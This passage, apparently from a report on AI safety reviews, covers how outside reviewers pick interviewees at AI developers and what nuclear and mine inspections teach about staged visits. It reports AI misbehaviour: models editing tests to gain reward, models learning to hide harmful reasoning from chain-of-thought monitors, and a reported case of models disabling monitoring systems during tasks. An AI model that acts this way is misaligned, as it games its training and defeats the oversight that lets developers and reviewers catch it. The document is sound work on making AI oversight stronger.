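The reviewer selects senior staff and managers purposively, using code history, incident records and report authorship. The reviewer draws the six junior staff at random within their teams, because junior people appear less often in these records. With the four people from outside the teams, that makes ten random interviews, six purposive ones and four referrals.

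Introductory meetings with heads of department shouldn't count towards the 20. Similarly, the PCAOB doesn't treat it as sampling when auditors look at a few transactions just to understand how a company works.

The four random interviews outside the main teams will often produce nothing, and a developer may call them a waste of time. The plan includes them because the reviewer could be wrong about which teams matter. If all ten informed people are among the 100 outside the four teams, these interviews have about a 35% chance of reaching at least one of them, while the other 12 planned interviews would reach none. Random selection also protects the people interviewed, because an engineer whose name was drawn can truthfully tell a suspicious manager that the choice was random.

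The reviewer should save the referral interviews until they have met at least eight people. By then, two or three interviewees may have named the same engineer, or mentioned a team that wasn't in the plan. It is better to take referrals from different people, and no more than one from a manager, since four names from one head of evaluations would amount to a curated list. If nobody suggests anyone useful, the reviewer can choose the remaining interviewees at random.

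Holding back four interviews also lets the reviewer concentrate on one team later. Four random interviews in evaluations would have about a 70% chance of reaching at least one of the ten informed people there. If early answers about the test don't match, the reviewer can use the four spare interviews on random picks from the same team, and the chance with all eight is 92%. The plan differs slightly from this because the reviewer picks two of the first four evaluations interviewees on purpose. Whether that helps depends on how well the records identify the right people.

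The reviewer should draw a few reserve names for each group before anyone has declined, so that replacements are also chosen at random.

A reviewer with time for only ten interviews can halve most of the plan by interviewing two people each from evaluations and post-training, one each from security and safety research, two people drawn at random from everyone else, and two referrals. That leaves room for one manager at most, but the reviewer could get the managers' account from the safety case and written questions, and use the interviews for people whose accounts aren't in writing.

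## Reaching frontline researchers in evaluations, post-training and security

Frontline staff are the people who run the tests, training and security work themselves. It is better to request interviews with those who did particular jobs. If a reviewer asks for "someone from evaluations", the developer may send a person who formats the charts, and the reviewer may learn little.

| Group | Roles to ask for | Safety claims they can help check |
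|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Whoever tuned the prompts and tools for a test, launched the runs, or read the transcripts | The model can't do a certain dangerous task |
| Post-training | Whoever wrote the graders, watched the training run, or tried out early snapshots | The model has no dangerous goals, and its written reasoning would show them if it did |
| Security | Whoever approves exceptions, answers alarms, or administers access to the weights | Nobody can steal the model, and it can't act unmonitored |

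### Evaluations: effort, discarded runs and thresholds

A developer's claim that a model can't do something depends on how hard the evaluations team tried to get the model to do it. A model that solves a task in one attempt out of ten will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time. A manager sees the score, but the engineer who ran the test knows how many attempts the model got and whether the team ran out of time before trying a better set of tools.

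Anthropic argued in its 2025 sabotage report that Claude Opus 4 often makes clear errors on tasks that take more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought the model might reliably do hour-long software tasks in a very expensive setup, such as one that takes a vote across 1,000 attempts, and Anthropic had published no results from such a setup. METR called this a minor issue because the method would be impractical and serious sabotage would need far more than an hour of reliable work. But it could be a major issue with a more capable model, and the engineers who tune the tests would know whether anyone had tried such a setup.

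METR also asked Anthropic to confirm that METR's access to the model was good enough to match the best performance anyone at the company had seen. A head of evaluations might answer from the reported scores, but an engineer may have gotten the best performance informally and never turned it into a formal result.

Teams discard runs for good reasons, such as a crashed test environment or a grader that marked correct answers wrong. The reviewer needs to know whether the team discarded every run with the same fault. If a fault affected twelve runs and the team threw out only the four with worrying scores, whoever reran those four will probably remember, but their manager may have seen only a note about faulty runs.

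Thresholds, the scores or abilities that trigger stronger safeguards, can change too. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* covers a public example from May 2025. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it had a model at the third. It then released Opus 4 at the third level without defining the fourth in the way it had promised. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old policy, and later that its current policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4. The policy still lacked the "warning sign evaluations" that the company had also originally promised.

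Outsiders could work this out because Anthropic publishes its policies with a marked-up copy of the changes. But a team can change the pass mark of an internal test without any public record. The person who set the mark would know whether the team changed it before or after seeing the model's score, which usually matters more than the size of the change.

### Post-training: rewards, graders and misbehaviour

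In much of post-training, a grader (a program or another AI model) scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The engineer who wrote the grader knows what it checks, which may differ from what a manager says the team meant to reward. For example, if the grader checks only that a program passes its tests, a model can earn a high score by editing the tests.

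Reviewers also need to find out whether the graders saw the model's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and a monitor can check it for signs of a harmful plan. But if a grader also reads it and gives low scores to alarming passages, the model may learn to omit those passages while still following the same plan. The monitor would then find nothing, and the developer might take that as evidence of good behaviour. This can happen by accident if an engineer passes the full transcript to a grader that needed only the final answer.

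Engineers who watched the training run can describe misbehaviour that the team found and tried to remove. Anthropic trained Opus 4 against the reward hacks it caught. METR worried that this might have taught the model to hide its hacks. Anthropic's main evidence against this was that mentions of hacks in the model's reasoning declined at about the same rate as the hacks themselves. METR wasn't convinced, because nobody knows what rates to expect from a model that is learning to hide its hacks. An engineer who worked on the hack detector could at least tell a reviewer which hacks it missed at first and how the team found them.

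### How METR's questions exposed a miscommunication at Anthropic

METR's 2025 review of the sabotage report includes the clearest public example of a reviewer's questions leading a developer to correct a belief about its own training. The review began on August 20, when Anthropic shared a draft of the report. Early on, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that the model had not received negative rewards for writing about scheming, deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning.

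Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. In the published version, Anthropic acknowledged internal miscommunications that "became clear only in response to questions from METR" and said that working with METR had sped up some changes in its practices.

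The correction affected METR's assessment. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could hardly hide a deceptive motive without reasoning about it in writing, where someone would probably notice. METR answered that a model might learn not to write down such reasoning, especially if training had pushed it that way. METR rated this a significant issue.

METR's account doesn't support crediting this discovery to interviews with frontline staff. Anthropic's first answer was part of its response to the checklist, and the correction followed a request for more detail on five subjects. METR says that Anthropic answered some of these requests in writing and others in calls, but not how it answered this one.

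METR had also arranged separate structured interviews to check Anthropic's answers to the checklist, and wanted to interview employees who had not seen those answers. Anthropic posted an open call for knowledgeable volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that person's beliefs and the company's answers. METR doesn't say when the interview took place, and it may have been after the correction.

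A follow-up question and Anthropic's willingness to check its own answer revealed the problem, which the one structured interview apparently missed. A reviewer with time for only one method might do better with persistent written questions. But this method relied on Anthropic to investigate honestly, and METR said at the time that its practices would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review. Interviews with the right engineers would have given METR a second source. In a case like this, the reviewer should meet both the person who maintains the graders and the person who relies on the reasoning for monitoring, since a miscommunication may leave each with only some of the facts.

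Later events suggest that a reviewer should repeat those interviews for every new model. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes further incidents of accidental training against the chain of thought (CoT). It argues that such training gives a misleading picture of current models, and that later models could inherit the habit of obscuring their reasoning. It also notes that Anthropic doesn't rely much on readable reasoning for the claims in its risk report, which limits the damage to those claims. The subject came up again in Anthropic's August 2026 report. thezvi's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), has one section headed "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot" and another about direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

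### Security: exceptions, incidents and access to the weights

The engineer who approves exceptions to the security rules knows who is exempt from them. Most exceptions start as temporary. For example, a cluster may run without a monitor until a bug is fixed. Each team tends to know only about its own exceptions, but an approver sees many of them and may remember which ones should have ended months ago.

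Developers often support a safety case by saying that they have found no serious incidents. METR told Anthropic that this argument would be more convincing if the company put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents and shared them with reviewers. Until a developer does that, on-call engineers are the best source on near misses. They also see events before anyone has classified them. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI has disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks. An on-call engineer might mistake something like that for a broken monitor, fix it, and never file a report.

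To find out who can access the weights, the reviewer should interview whoever administers the permissions, who may work in an infrastructure team instead of security. The official list may name 30 employees, but the administrator also knows about automated accounts, people who can grant themselves access, and AI agents that run with an employee's permissions. Agents matter because the claim that a model can't copy itself out of the company depends on what the model can access as well as what people can. Another of thezvi's headings on Anthropic's August report refers to unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

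### Getting past deadlines, secrecy and gatekeepers

Frontline staff are hardest to meet just before a release, when they also know the most about last-minute changes. If the review is meant to inform the release decision, interviews held afterwards come too late. The reviewer can ask for a few half-hour interviews before the release, with whoever ran the final evaluations and whoever approved the last exceptions, and book longer ones for the two weeks after it. The reviewer should fix the dates at the start, because interviews can slip even when no release is pending. The models METR reviewed were already public, but it had held only one structured interview by the time Anthropic (2025) finalised its sabotage report on October 26, nearly ten weeks after METR's review began.

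Security teams share information on a need-to-know basis and rarely think outsiders qualify. Reviewers can help by having strict confidentiality rules of their own. METR (2026) limits information about non-public models, including which developer it is working with, to the researchers directly involved, who discuss it only by codename. For the sabotage review, Anthropic at first shared its drafts with a small team inside METR and later let METR widen the group. A review team could likewise have one member cleared to interview security staff. That person could learn how many exceptions are open, and for how long, without learning where the weak points are.

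Rules about which subjects staff may discuss can still hide a safety problem. Reuters reports that Anthropic keeps customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture off limits to METR. Some architectures, or internal designs, may let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. An engineer could probably tell METR that a new model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but might not be allowed to explain why. When a subject is off limits for good reasons, the reviewer should ask whether staff may at least describe its effects on safety.

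Developers usually give a reviewer one point of contact, who can filter requests unintentionally, for example by not passing on an invitation to an engineer they think is too busy. A sympathetic contact helps, but only while they keep the job. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, argued inside the company that METR might not get enough access, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI dismissed him about five weeks after METR published its findings.

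The simplest remedy is for the reviewer to contact interviewees directly and use the point of contact only for problems. METR was able to do this at Anthropic, where it also shared a Slack channel with staff. If the developer insists on a go-between, the reviewer can ask for two from different departments and keep a dated log of requests, which makes it easier to show that an interview never happened because nobody answered. Transluce has agreed a way to appeal beyond its contact and will publish which requests OpenAI declined, so the contact has less reason to leave an awkward request unanswered.

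### The dismissals at OpenAI

Scheduling, secrecy and fear of losing their jobs can all keep employees from talking to a reviewer. That fear became a public issue in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

The Wall Street Journal has published the fullest account. On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The security staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to an outside researcher.

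Balesni says the investigators named that researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt had worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation. He denies passing confidential information to The Information, and the three researchers deny sharing any outside the company. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal on keeping models' reasoning readable. OpenAI dismissed all three on October 1, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

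OpenAI says it fired the three for violating clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It said many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations, and that it would continue to forgive good-faith mistakes. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

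The researchers say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled and gave them different reasons. Korbak says the company told him he had dealt with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". Wang says it told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access almost a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI says the access itself wasn't the problem.

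CNBC (2026) reports that Balesni and Korbak believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Their own posts are a little less clear about this. According to The Indian Express, Korbak wrote that he believed the real cause was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. According to the Associated Press, Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Both men may hold more than one of these beliefs. OpenAI disputes the claims about both evaluators and safety concerns.

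Balesni says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their personal phones for messages to the three or to third parties. Korbak says he has heard from colleagues who are now afraid to raise safety concerns. Wang has said she worries employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Colleagues who were not afraid had less reason to contact the three, so outsiders cannot tell how common the fear is.

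The three also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI has not cut ties, and in November it named METR as one of its four embedded reviewers, though with a narrower scope than METR had proposed. In late November, thezvi reported that all three researchers found the new terms unacceptable because they would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

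Earlier, in April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks after an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. These cases suggest that staff can misjudge what they may share, or at least disagree with the company about it, and lose their jobs as a result. They don't show that OpenAI punishes contact with reviewers, and a company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets.

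An engineer deciding whether to talk to a reviewer benefits from clear written rules on how staff may deal with auditors, whether OpenAI or the three researchers it dismissed are right about what happened. If OpenAI is right, such rules and an approved way to talk to METR might have prevented some of the trouble. If the researchers are right, rules alone wouldn't have saved their jobs, but they would have made the dismissals harder to justify. Korbak himself has called for such rules.

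### Ways for staff to come forward

Staff sometimes approach reviewers for reasons other than a complaint. A note in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that an Anthropic employee started the exercise in which METR worked inside the company to test its defences. Employees with a complaint have more reason to want privacy, but investigations don't always offer it. When OpenAI's board commissioned an inquiry into Sam Altman after briefly removing him in 2023, employees had no way to share information with the investigators confidentially, according to a Washington Post report cited in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

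The first step is to send all staff the notice that the access agreement should already provide for. It should come from the chief executive or the head of research. It should name the reviewer, list the closed subjects and the approved ways to get in touch, and tell staff that they can contact the reviewer without a manager's permission. Anthropic has done part of this. According to The Wall Street Journal, it told employees to share information with METR and named closed categories. Under the terms of Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation with unapproved staff, so a notice there would have to warn them of this.

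A notice that only asks for volunteers may not attract many, because answering it can identify them to their employer. This may have happened to anyone who answered Anthropic's open call on Slack. METR also had the right to contact other employees, which was probably more useful than the open call because it didn't depend on anyone replying in front of colleagues.

The reviewer should also give employees a direct way to send messages that the developer has approved but can't read. OpenAI counted the use of an unapproved app against the researchers it dismissed, so a reviewer who offers staff a private Signal number without the developer's approval could put them at risk. Privacy is harder to arrange when reviewers work on the developer's equipment, as METR's team does at Anthropic, because the developer can presumably read messages on its own systems. The reviewer could run a web form on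 its own servers and ask the developer to name it in the notice. Employees should open the form on a personal device, and the developer should promise in writing not to search phones for messages sent through it. The developer may want an exception for investigating a real leak, and each use of that exception could require approval from someone outside management.

Open office hours suit people who aren't sure whether what they know is important. The reviewer sits in a meeting room for two hours a week and answers anyone's questions about the review. Most visitors will have something trivial to ask, so people with a serious concern can visit without standing out. The room shouldn't be next to the security team or an executive's office. Office hours work badly if only three people ever turn up, so the reviewer might invite whole teams to hear how the review works.

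Staff can also correct the developer without an interview if they can see what it has told the reviewer. METR asked Anthropic to share its checklist internally so that employees could review the company's answers. If the company wrote that training put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning, an engineer who knew otherwise could object to that specific claim. But METR also wanted interviewees who had not seen the answers. A reviewer who wants both should hold the interviews before circulating the answers.

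### Hiding volunteers among other interviewees

METR proposed in October that developers allow private staff interviews, but colleagues may still work out who privately contacted the reviewer by noticing who leaves their desk for an hour. The reviewer can protect these volunteers by also interviewing randomly chosen members of the same team and inviting everyone in the same way.

Suppose one engineer in a team of 40 comes forward, and the reviewer draws seven more names from the team to interview. A manager who learns that one of the eight volunteered, and has no other clue, has a one-in-eight chance of guessing who it was. The protection is stronger if the reviewer interviews eight people from every team of that size, whether or not anyone has volunteered, because the manager then can't tell from the interviews whether there was a volunteer. If the manager thinks there is a 30% chance that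 one of the eight volunteered, the chance for each interviewee is only about 4%.

Managers usually have other clues. If one of the eight has complained about the monitor before, the manager may think that person four times as likely to volunteer as any of the others. Assuming there was one volunteer, the chance that it was the complainer is then 4 in 11, or 36%. That is uncomfortably high, but if only the volunteer were interviewed, the manager would be certain.

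The method mostly fails in a team of five. With one extra name, the manager has a one-in-two chance of guessing who volunteered. Interviewing all five lowers the chance to one in five, but it is still one in two for a known complainer. Interviewing the whole team tells the manager nothing new about who volunteered, though it takes up a quarter of a 20-interview plan.

In a small team, information can identify its source however many people the reviewer meets. If only two of a team's five members were on shift when a monitor failed, a published remark about the failure points to those two. The reviewer can instead treat the remark as a lead, request the logs for all monitors over several months, and publish what the logs contain. It may also help to interview extra people from across the security department and describe the interviews only at that level. Neither method works if there are no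 records and only one person knew.

If any interviewee volunteered, the reviewer must not tell the developer that it drew every name at random. It can truthfully say that it drew some names at random and chose others, and decline to say which. In its own analysis, it should keep the volunteers separate from the random sample.

Before interviewing volunteers from small teams, the reviewer should tell them how likely their managers are to work out who spoke. Some will decide to say nothing more, and the reviewer should let them.

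## How nuclear reviewers and inspectors guard against staged visits

Even if a reviewer chooses every interviewee, the developer can brief the interviewees beforehand and tidy up the work the reviewer will see. In a staged visit, the host shows the reviewer prepared people and conditions instead of ordinary ones, as when factory managers coach workers before an audit. Nuclear power plants have hosted outside reviewers for more than 40 years, and the reviewing bodies have published much of their method. These reviewers include peer reviewers, who mostly work at other plants and come by arrangement to give advice, and government inspectors, who in the United States can arrive without notice.

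### Peer reviews by WANO and INPO

According to Nuclear Engineering International, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), a membership body for companies that run nuclear plants, began peer reviews as a voluntary pilot in 1991 and now requires its members to host them. WANO's *Peer Review* describes visits by a team from outside the member's organisation about every four years, with a follow-up after two. In the United States, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up in 1979, runs these reviews.

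A WANO team usually has 18 to 25 experts, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which INPO helped write. They look at operations, maintenance, engineering, training and several other areas. They also watch operating crews handle simulated emergencies and, when possible, real startups, shutdowns and refuelling. At the two-year mark, INPO makes a smaller visit with a team of four, or more if the plant is doing badly.

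The published accounts contain little about who picks the interviewees. But teams also learn a great deal from watching work, and the shift rota largely determines whom they watch. The plant writes the rota and knows when the team is coming, so it could put its best crew on that week. INPO partly guards against this by observing some work before the main visit, during refuelling or at other busy times, when time pressure makes staging harder.

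INPO also collects performance data between visits and sends each US station's leaders a summary twice a quarter. A plant that looks excellent for one week but has two years of poor equipment records will attract questions.

The team's experience also helps protect against staging. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people from the industry for short assignments in 2025, and about a third of its technical staff are on longer loans. A maintenance supervisor from another plant knows what a normal repair looks like and how long it takes, and may be suspicious of a demonstration that goes too smoothly.

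INPO and its members keep the reports confidential, although the industry's insurer can see reports on the plants it covers. Confidentiality probably makes plant managers more willing to show their problems, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing how often plants have successfully staged a visit.

### Who decides whom an OSART team meets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, has run Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) missions since 1982. The company that runs a plant requests a mission through its national regulator 18 to 24 months ahead. The team has up to 16 experts, none of them from the host country, according to the IAEA's *How to OSART* (2023). Reviewers need at least ten years of nuclear experience.

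The IAEA's *OSART Guidelines* (2022) are detailed enough to show who controls each step.

| Step | What happens | Who decides whom the team meets |
|---|---|---|
| Preparatory meeting, 12–18 months before | The team's leaders spend three days at the plant and train its staff in the review method | The IAEA and the plant agree which areas to cover |
| Preparation | The plant assesses itself and sends the team an information package | Senior managers name a counterpart for each area, and two for operations |
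| Interviews | Reviewers ask about gaps in the documents | The reviewer and the counterpart arrange them in advance |
| Planned observation | The reviewer finds out what work is scheduled and picks some of it | The reviewer picks the job, and the plant's rota determines who does it |
| Unplanned observation | The reviewer watches work that comes up, sometimes at night or on a weekend | Mostly the reviewer |
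| Follow-up questions | A liaison officer from the plant directs the team to people who can clear up a misunderstanding | The liaison officer suggests names |

The plant has the most influence over formal interviews. Counterparts, the plant employees who each work with one reviewer throughout the mission, help to arrange these interviews. They are also supposed to take responsibility for any problems the reviewer finds in their area, so even an honest counterpart has some reason to steer the choice of interviewees.

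Under the guidelines, reviewers should also avoid provoking or criticising senior management, and interviewees should understand that the purpose isn't to collect personal opinions or complaints. These rules suit a mission that the host invited and that the IAEA describes as neither an inspection nor an audit. They are much less suitable for an AI safety reviewer, because an engineer's opinion that a test is misleading may be the most useful thing they can offer.

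The IAEA helps plants prepare for missions, and a plant can send staff to observe missions elsewhere before its own. WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) gives similar help to managers of new plants, because existing guidance was written for reviewers. Much of this preparation improves safety. A plant that finds a faulty procedure a year before the mission can fix it, and the OSART report gives credit for problems that the plant has identified and has a sound plan to solve. A safety reviewer could give an AI developer the same credit for disclosing a discarded test at the start of a review. But training staff to find faults also teaches them what reviewers look for.

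### Watching work and choosing people on the spot

An OSART mission lasts about two and a half weeks, typically with nine days of reviewing. Under the guidelines, reviewers should give priority to direct observation, and the plant should keep to its normal work schedule.

Reviewers should start watching work in the first few days, so that their observations can guide the rest of the mission. They look for jobs that matter to safety, are complex enough to have a written procedure, and need several departments to cooperate. For a longer job, according to the guidelines, several half-hour periods spread over a day can reveal more than one three-hour period. The guidelines don't give staging as a reason, but a crew will find it harder to keep up a good performance all day, not knowing when the reviewer will come back, than for a single three-hour visit.

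Reviewers also watch the workers collect their tools beforehand and follow the paperwork afterwards. They may note how many managers they see in the area. After one operator answers a question, they should ask another operator the same question. In these conversations they hear from people whom nobody nominated and who have had no time to compare answers.

The team's code of conduct says that observation may include weekends and backshifts (the evening and night shifts). Fewer managers are around then, and the staff on duty handle any fault that occurs when nobody senior is there to ask. A reviewer who works only office hours could spend two weeks at a plant without meeting some of these staff.

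These meetings aren't entirely private. Under the guidelines, the counterpart takes photographs in the field, so someone from the plant's management side is often within earshot. People who know they are being watched also tend to follow the procedure more carefully than usual, no matter who chose them.

### Agreeing the facts every day

At four o'clock on each review day, OSART reviewers spend half an hour going over their findings with their counterparts at the plant and try to agree on the facts. The whole team then meets from five to six, and the plant's liaison officer is welcome to attend and correct mistakes. By the end of the mission, the team and the plant have agreed on technical notes. The team alone is responsible for the conclusions it draws from the facts, and under its code of conduct, members should not back down if a counterpart becomes defensive.

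This practice catches errors while the people who can correct them are still nearby. A reviewer who misreads a log on Monday can find out that afternoon, before basing three days of questions on the mistake. The practice also makes it difficult for the plant to dispute the facts after seeing the report.

But the plant's managers also learn every afternoon what interests the team. If reviewers ask about a faulty valve on Monday and have arranged to interview two maintenance workers on Tuesday, a manager can talk to both that evening. The guidelines keep workers' names out of the notes, but the counterpart who arranged an interview already knows who was interviewed.

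A safety reviewer could keep most of the benefit by checking facts from documents and logs with the developer daily, but holding back anything an employee says in conversation until the interviews with that employee's team are over. For example, if a security engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off, the reviewer can interview the rest of the on-call staff before asking management about it.

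### The NRC's resident inspectors

The NRC keeps full-time resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant in the United States, usually at least two to a site. Under US regulations, the plant must give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to checks for identity, security and radiation safety (FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.50.70 Inspections*). AI developers promised embedded reviewers something similar in autumn 2026, but nuclear plants are legally required to provide this access.

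The same regulation requires the plant to make sure its employees and contractors don't announce an inspector's arrival or presence to others at the site unless the inspector asks them to. A guard who warns the control room that an inspector is walking over therefore breaks the rule, even if the inspector has been in the building since morning. A copy of the regulation that CustomsMobile checked in February 2026 has the same wording.

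Under the official 2014 edition from the GPO, the US government's printer, the NRC also supplies the furniture and communication equipment for the inspectors' office, so a worker who phones a resident inspector doesn't reach a phone the plant provided. METR's team at Anthropic, by contrast, works on Anthropic's equipment.

Resident inspectors choose whom to approach, and they can talk to workers at a shift change or beside a piece of broken equipment. Being allowed into the building doesn't oblige anyone to speak openly to them, but a worker who sees the same inspector every week has more chance to decide whether to trust them than one who meets a stranger for half an hour.

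### How the NRC selects interviewees

The NRC has separate procedures for formal interviews about safety culture, meaning how an organisation's values and habits affect safety. Under inspection procedure 95003, which is for plants with serious and persistent problems, the NRC first evaluates an assessment that the plant has commissioned from a third party, then plans and carries out its own.

For its own assessment, the NRC normally forms two focus groups from each department or function. If control room operators and security officers can't leave their posts for a group discussion, it suggests interviewing them alone or in pairs. Two different assessors also watch selected work in the department, so the NRC can compare what staff say with what they do.

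The most useful instructions for a safety reviewer are in the guidance on focus groups and interviews in the NRC's *Draft Enclosures 95003.02 A-F* (2008). It tells inspectors to check that the people who turn up are the ones the assessors selected, and to question any substitutes (NRC). If a manager has joined a group of frontline staff, the inspectors ask the manager to leave and offer a private meeting at another time. They then tell the group how they selected its members and that they will try not to attribute remarks to individuals, and remind everyone that the rest of the group will hear what they say.

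A reviewer at an AI developer could adopt all of these practices at no cost. Suppose the reviewer asks for the engineer who launched an evaluation, but the engineer's manager comes instead and says the engineer is busy. The reviewer can thank the manager, offer them a separate meeting, and rebook the engineer. A reviewer who hasn't decided in advance to do this will probably interview the manager out of politeness.

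Inspectors use procedure 93100 when there are concerns about whether staff feel free to raise safety problems. They read the plant's policies and training materials, and interview selected staff or hold focus groups. They may also watch supervisors and employees together, such as in pre-job briefings (NRC). If a policy says that anyone may stop unsafe work but nobody asks a question at five briefings, the inspectors can ask about this in the interviews. Under procedure 40100, which follows up an independent assessment of a plant's safety culture, the NRC also uses interviews and focus groups to hear staff's views directly.

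The NRC reserves 95003 inspections for plants with serious problems, so most plants never have one. In the *Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review Report* (2023), NRC staff recommended letting the agency do its own evaluations of safety culture at plants with milder problems. A safety reviewer at an AI developer has a similar reason to apply strict rules for choosing interviewees before an incident occurs.

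Choosing interviewees carefully doesn't help much if the plant has prepared everybody. *Responding to Regulatory Findings* (2013), by the management consultancy ScottMadden, describes preparing a plant owned by the utility PSEG for inspection 95002, the step below 95003. The project included a communications strategy with key messages for staff. The inspectors found no new problems and praised the station's safety culture, noting "excellent participation and energy" in the focus groups. The plant had a strong financial reason to do well, because ScottMadden estimates that preparing for a 95003 inspection would have cost $100–200 million.

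The staff may have been enthusiastic because the plant had improved, because they had learned what to say, or both. The inspectors' praise fits either explanation, and ScottMadden was describing its own success. To tell the explanations apart, an inspector would need evidence that a communications campaign can't easily change, such as whether workers had reported more faults in the previous six months and how quickly managers fixed them.

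### What reviewers missed at Davis-Besse and Fukushima

In March 2002, workers making repairs at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held in the cooling water. The leak had gone on for years, with resident inspectors at the plant the whole time.

The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the NRC had considered Davis-Besse a good performer and so had inspected it less and asked fewer questions. During a shutdown in 2000, plant staff photographed rust-coloured deposits on the reactor lid. An NRC inspector at the plant knew about deposits at the time but did not recognise how serious they were.

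The workers who cleaned the reactor lid in 2000 ran out of time and left some deposits in place. The following year, when the NRC asked plants about cracks in their reactor lids, the company gave a misleading account of its past inspections. It later admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements, and agreed to pay $28 million. An inspector would probably have learned more by asking the cleaning crew how much they had removed than by relying on the company's letters.

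INPO also evaluated plants in this period, but its reports are confidential, so the public can't easily judge how close its teams came to finding the problem. According to the NRC report, INPO started special review visits in 2003 in response to several notable leaks that had corroded parts of reactor cooling systems.

The inspectors at Davis-Besse had the access that AI reviewers are now asking for, and they were already on site, so nobody had to announce their arrival. But they were not suspicious enough. A reviewer who spends months inside a well-regarded developer could easily become too trusting as well, especially if its staff are friendly and its documents are good. As a precaution, the review team could bring in a colleague halfway through who has not met anyone at the company, and have them choose a few interviewees without seeing the earlier notes.

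Peer review drew a different criticism after March 2011, when a tsunami cut off power and cooling at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down. WANO's reviews had focused on how well staff ran a plant, and much less on whether its design could survive an extreme event or how staff would handle a severe accident. A WANO commission recommended widening the scope of the reviews, and WANO also made them more frequent.

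Fukushima also shows that reviewers can interview many frontline staff and still miss the people who know about a serious risk. In 2008, engineers working for the plant's owner, TEPCO, estimated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, far above what its defences allowed for. They did this work for the company's head office, so a team that spent three weeks with control room operators would probably have met nobody involved in it.

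WANO now reviews head offices as well as plants. Every member had had at least one of these corporate reviews by 2018, and WANO requires one every six years (Nuclear Plant Journal (2018)). At an AI developer, the equivalent of the head office might be a finance or infrastructure team that decided a monitor was too expensive to run everywhere. The engineers who operate the monitor may not know that anyone considered running it more widely.

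### Evidence on advance notice

The clearest case of a company using advance notice to defeat inspections comes from coal mining. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration later found that the operator, a subsidiary of Massey Energy, had routinely warned crews underground when inspectors arrived, which the law forbids.

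The warnings went from the surface by radio and telephone. Crews could improve the ventilation or cover up other violations while an inspector traveled to where they were working. The mine's head of security went to prison for lying to investigators about the warnings and for trying to have records destroyed. A superintendent pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct inspectors.

The ban on advance notice did not by itself prevent the warnings, but it let prosecutors treat them as a crime. An AI developer that warns its staff about a reviewer will usually have broken no rule.

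The best experimental evidence points the other way. *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers et al., 2017) reports a randomised trial of 23 public hospitals in Denmark, with 12 assigned to unannounced visits and 11 to announced ones. Trained surveyors assessed every hospital against the same 113 indicators of quality and safety.

The rate of non-compliance was 0.6 percentage points lower in unannounced visits than in announced ones, a difference well within the range of chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher, so surprise is unlikely to have exposed many more problems of the kind the surveyors were measuring.

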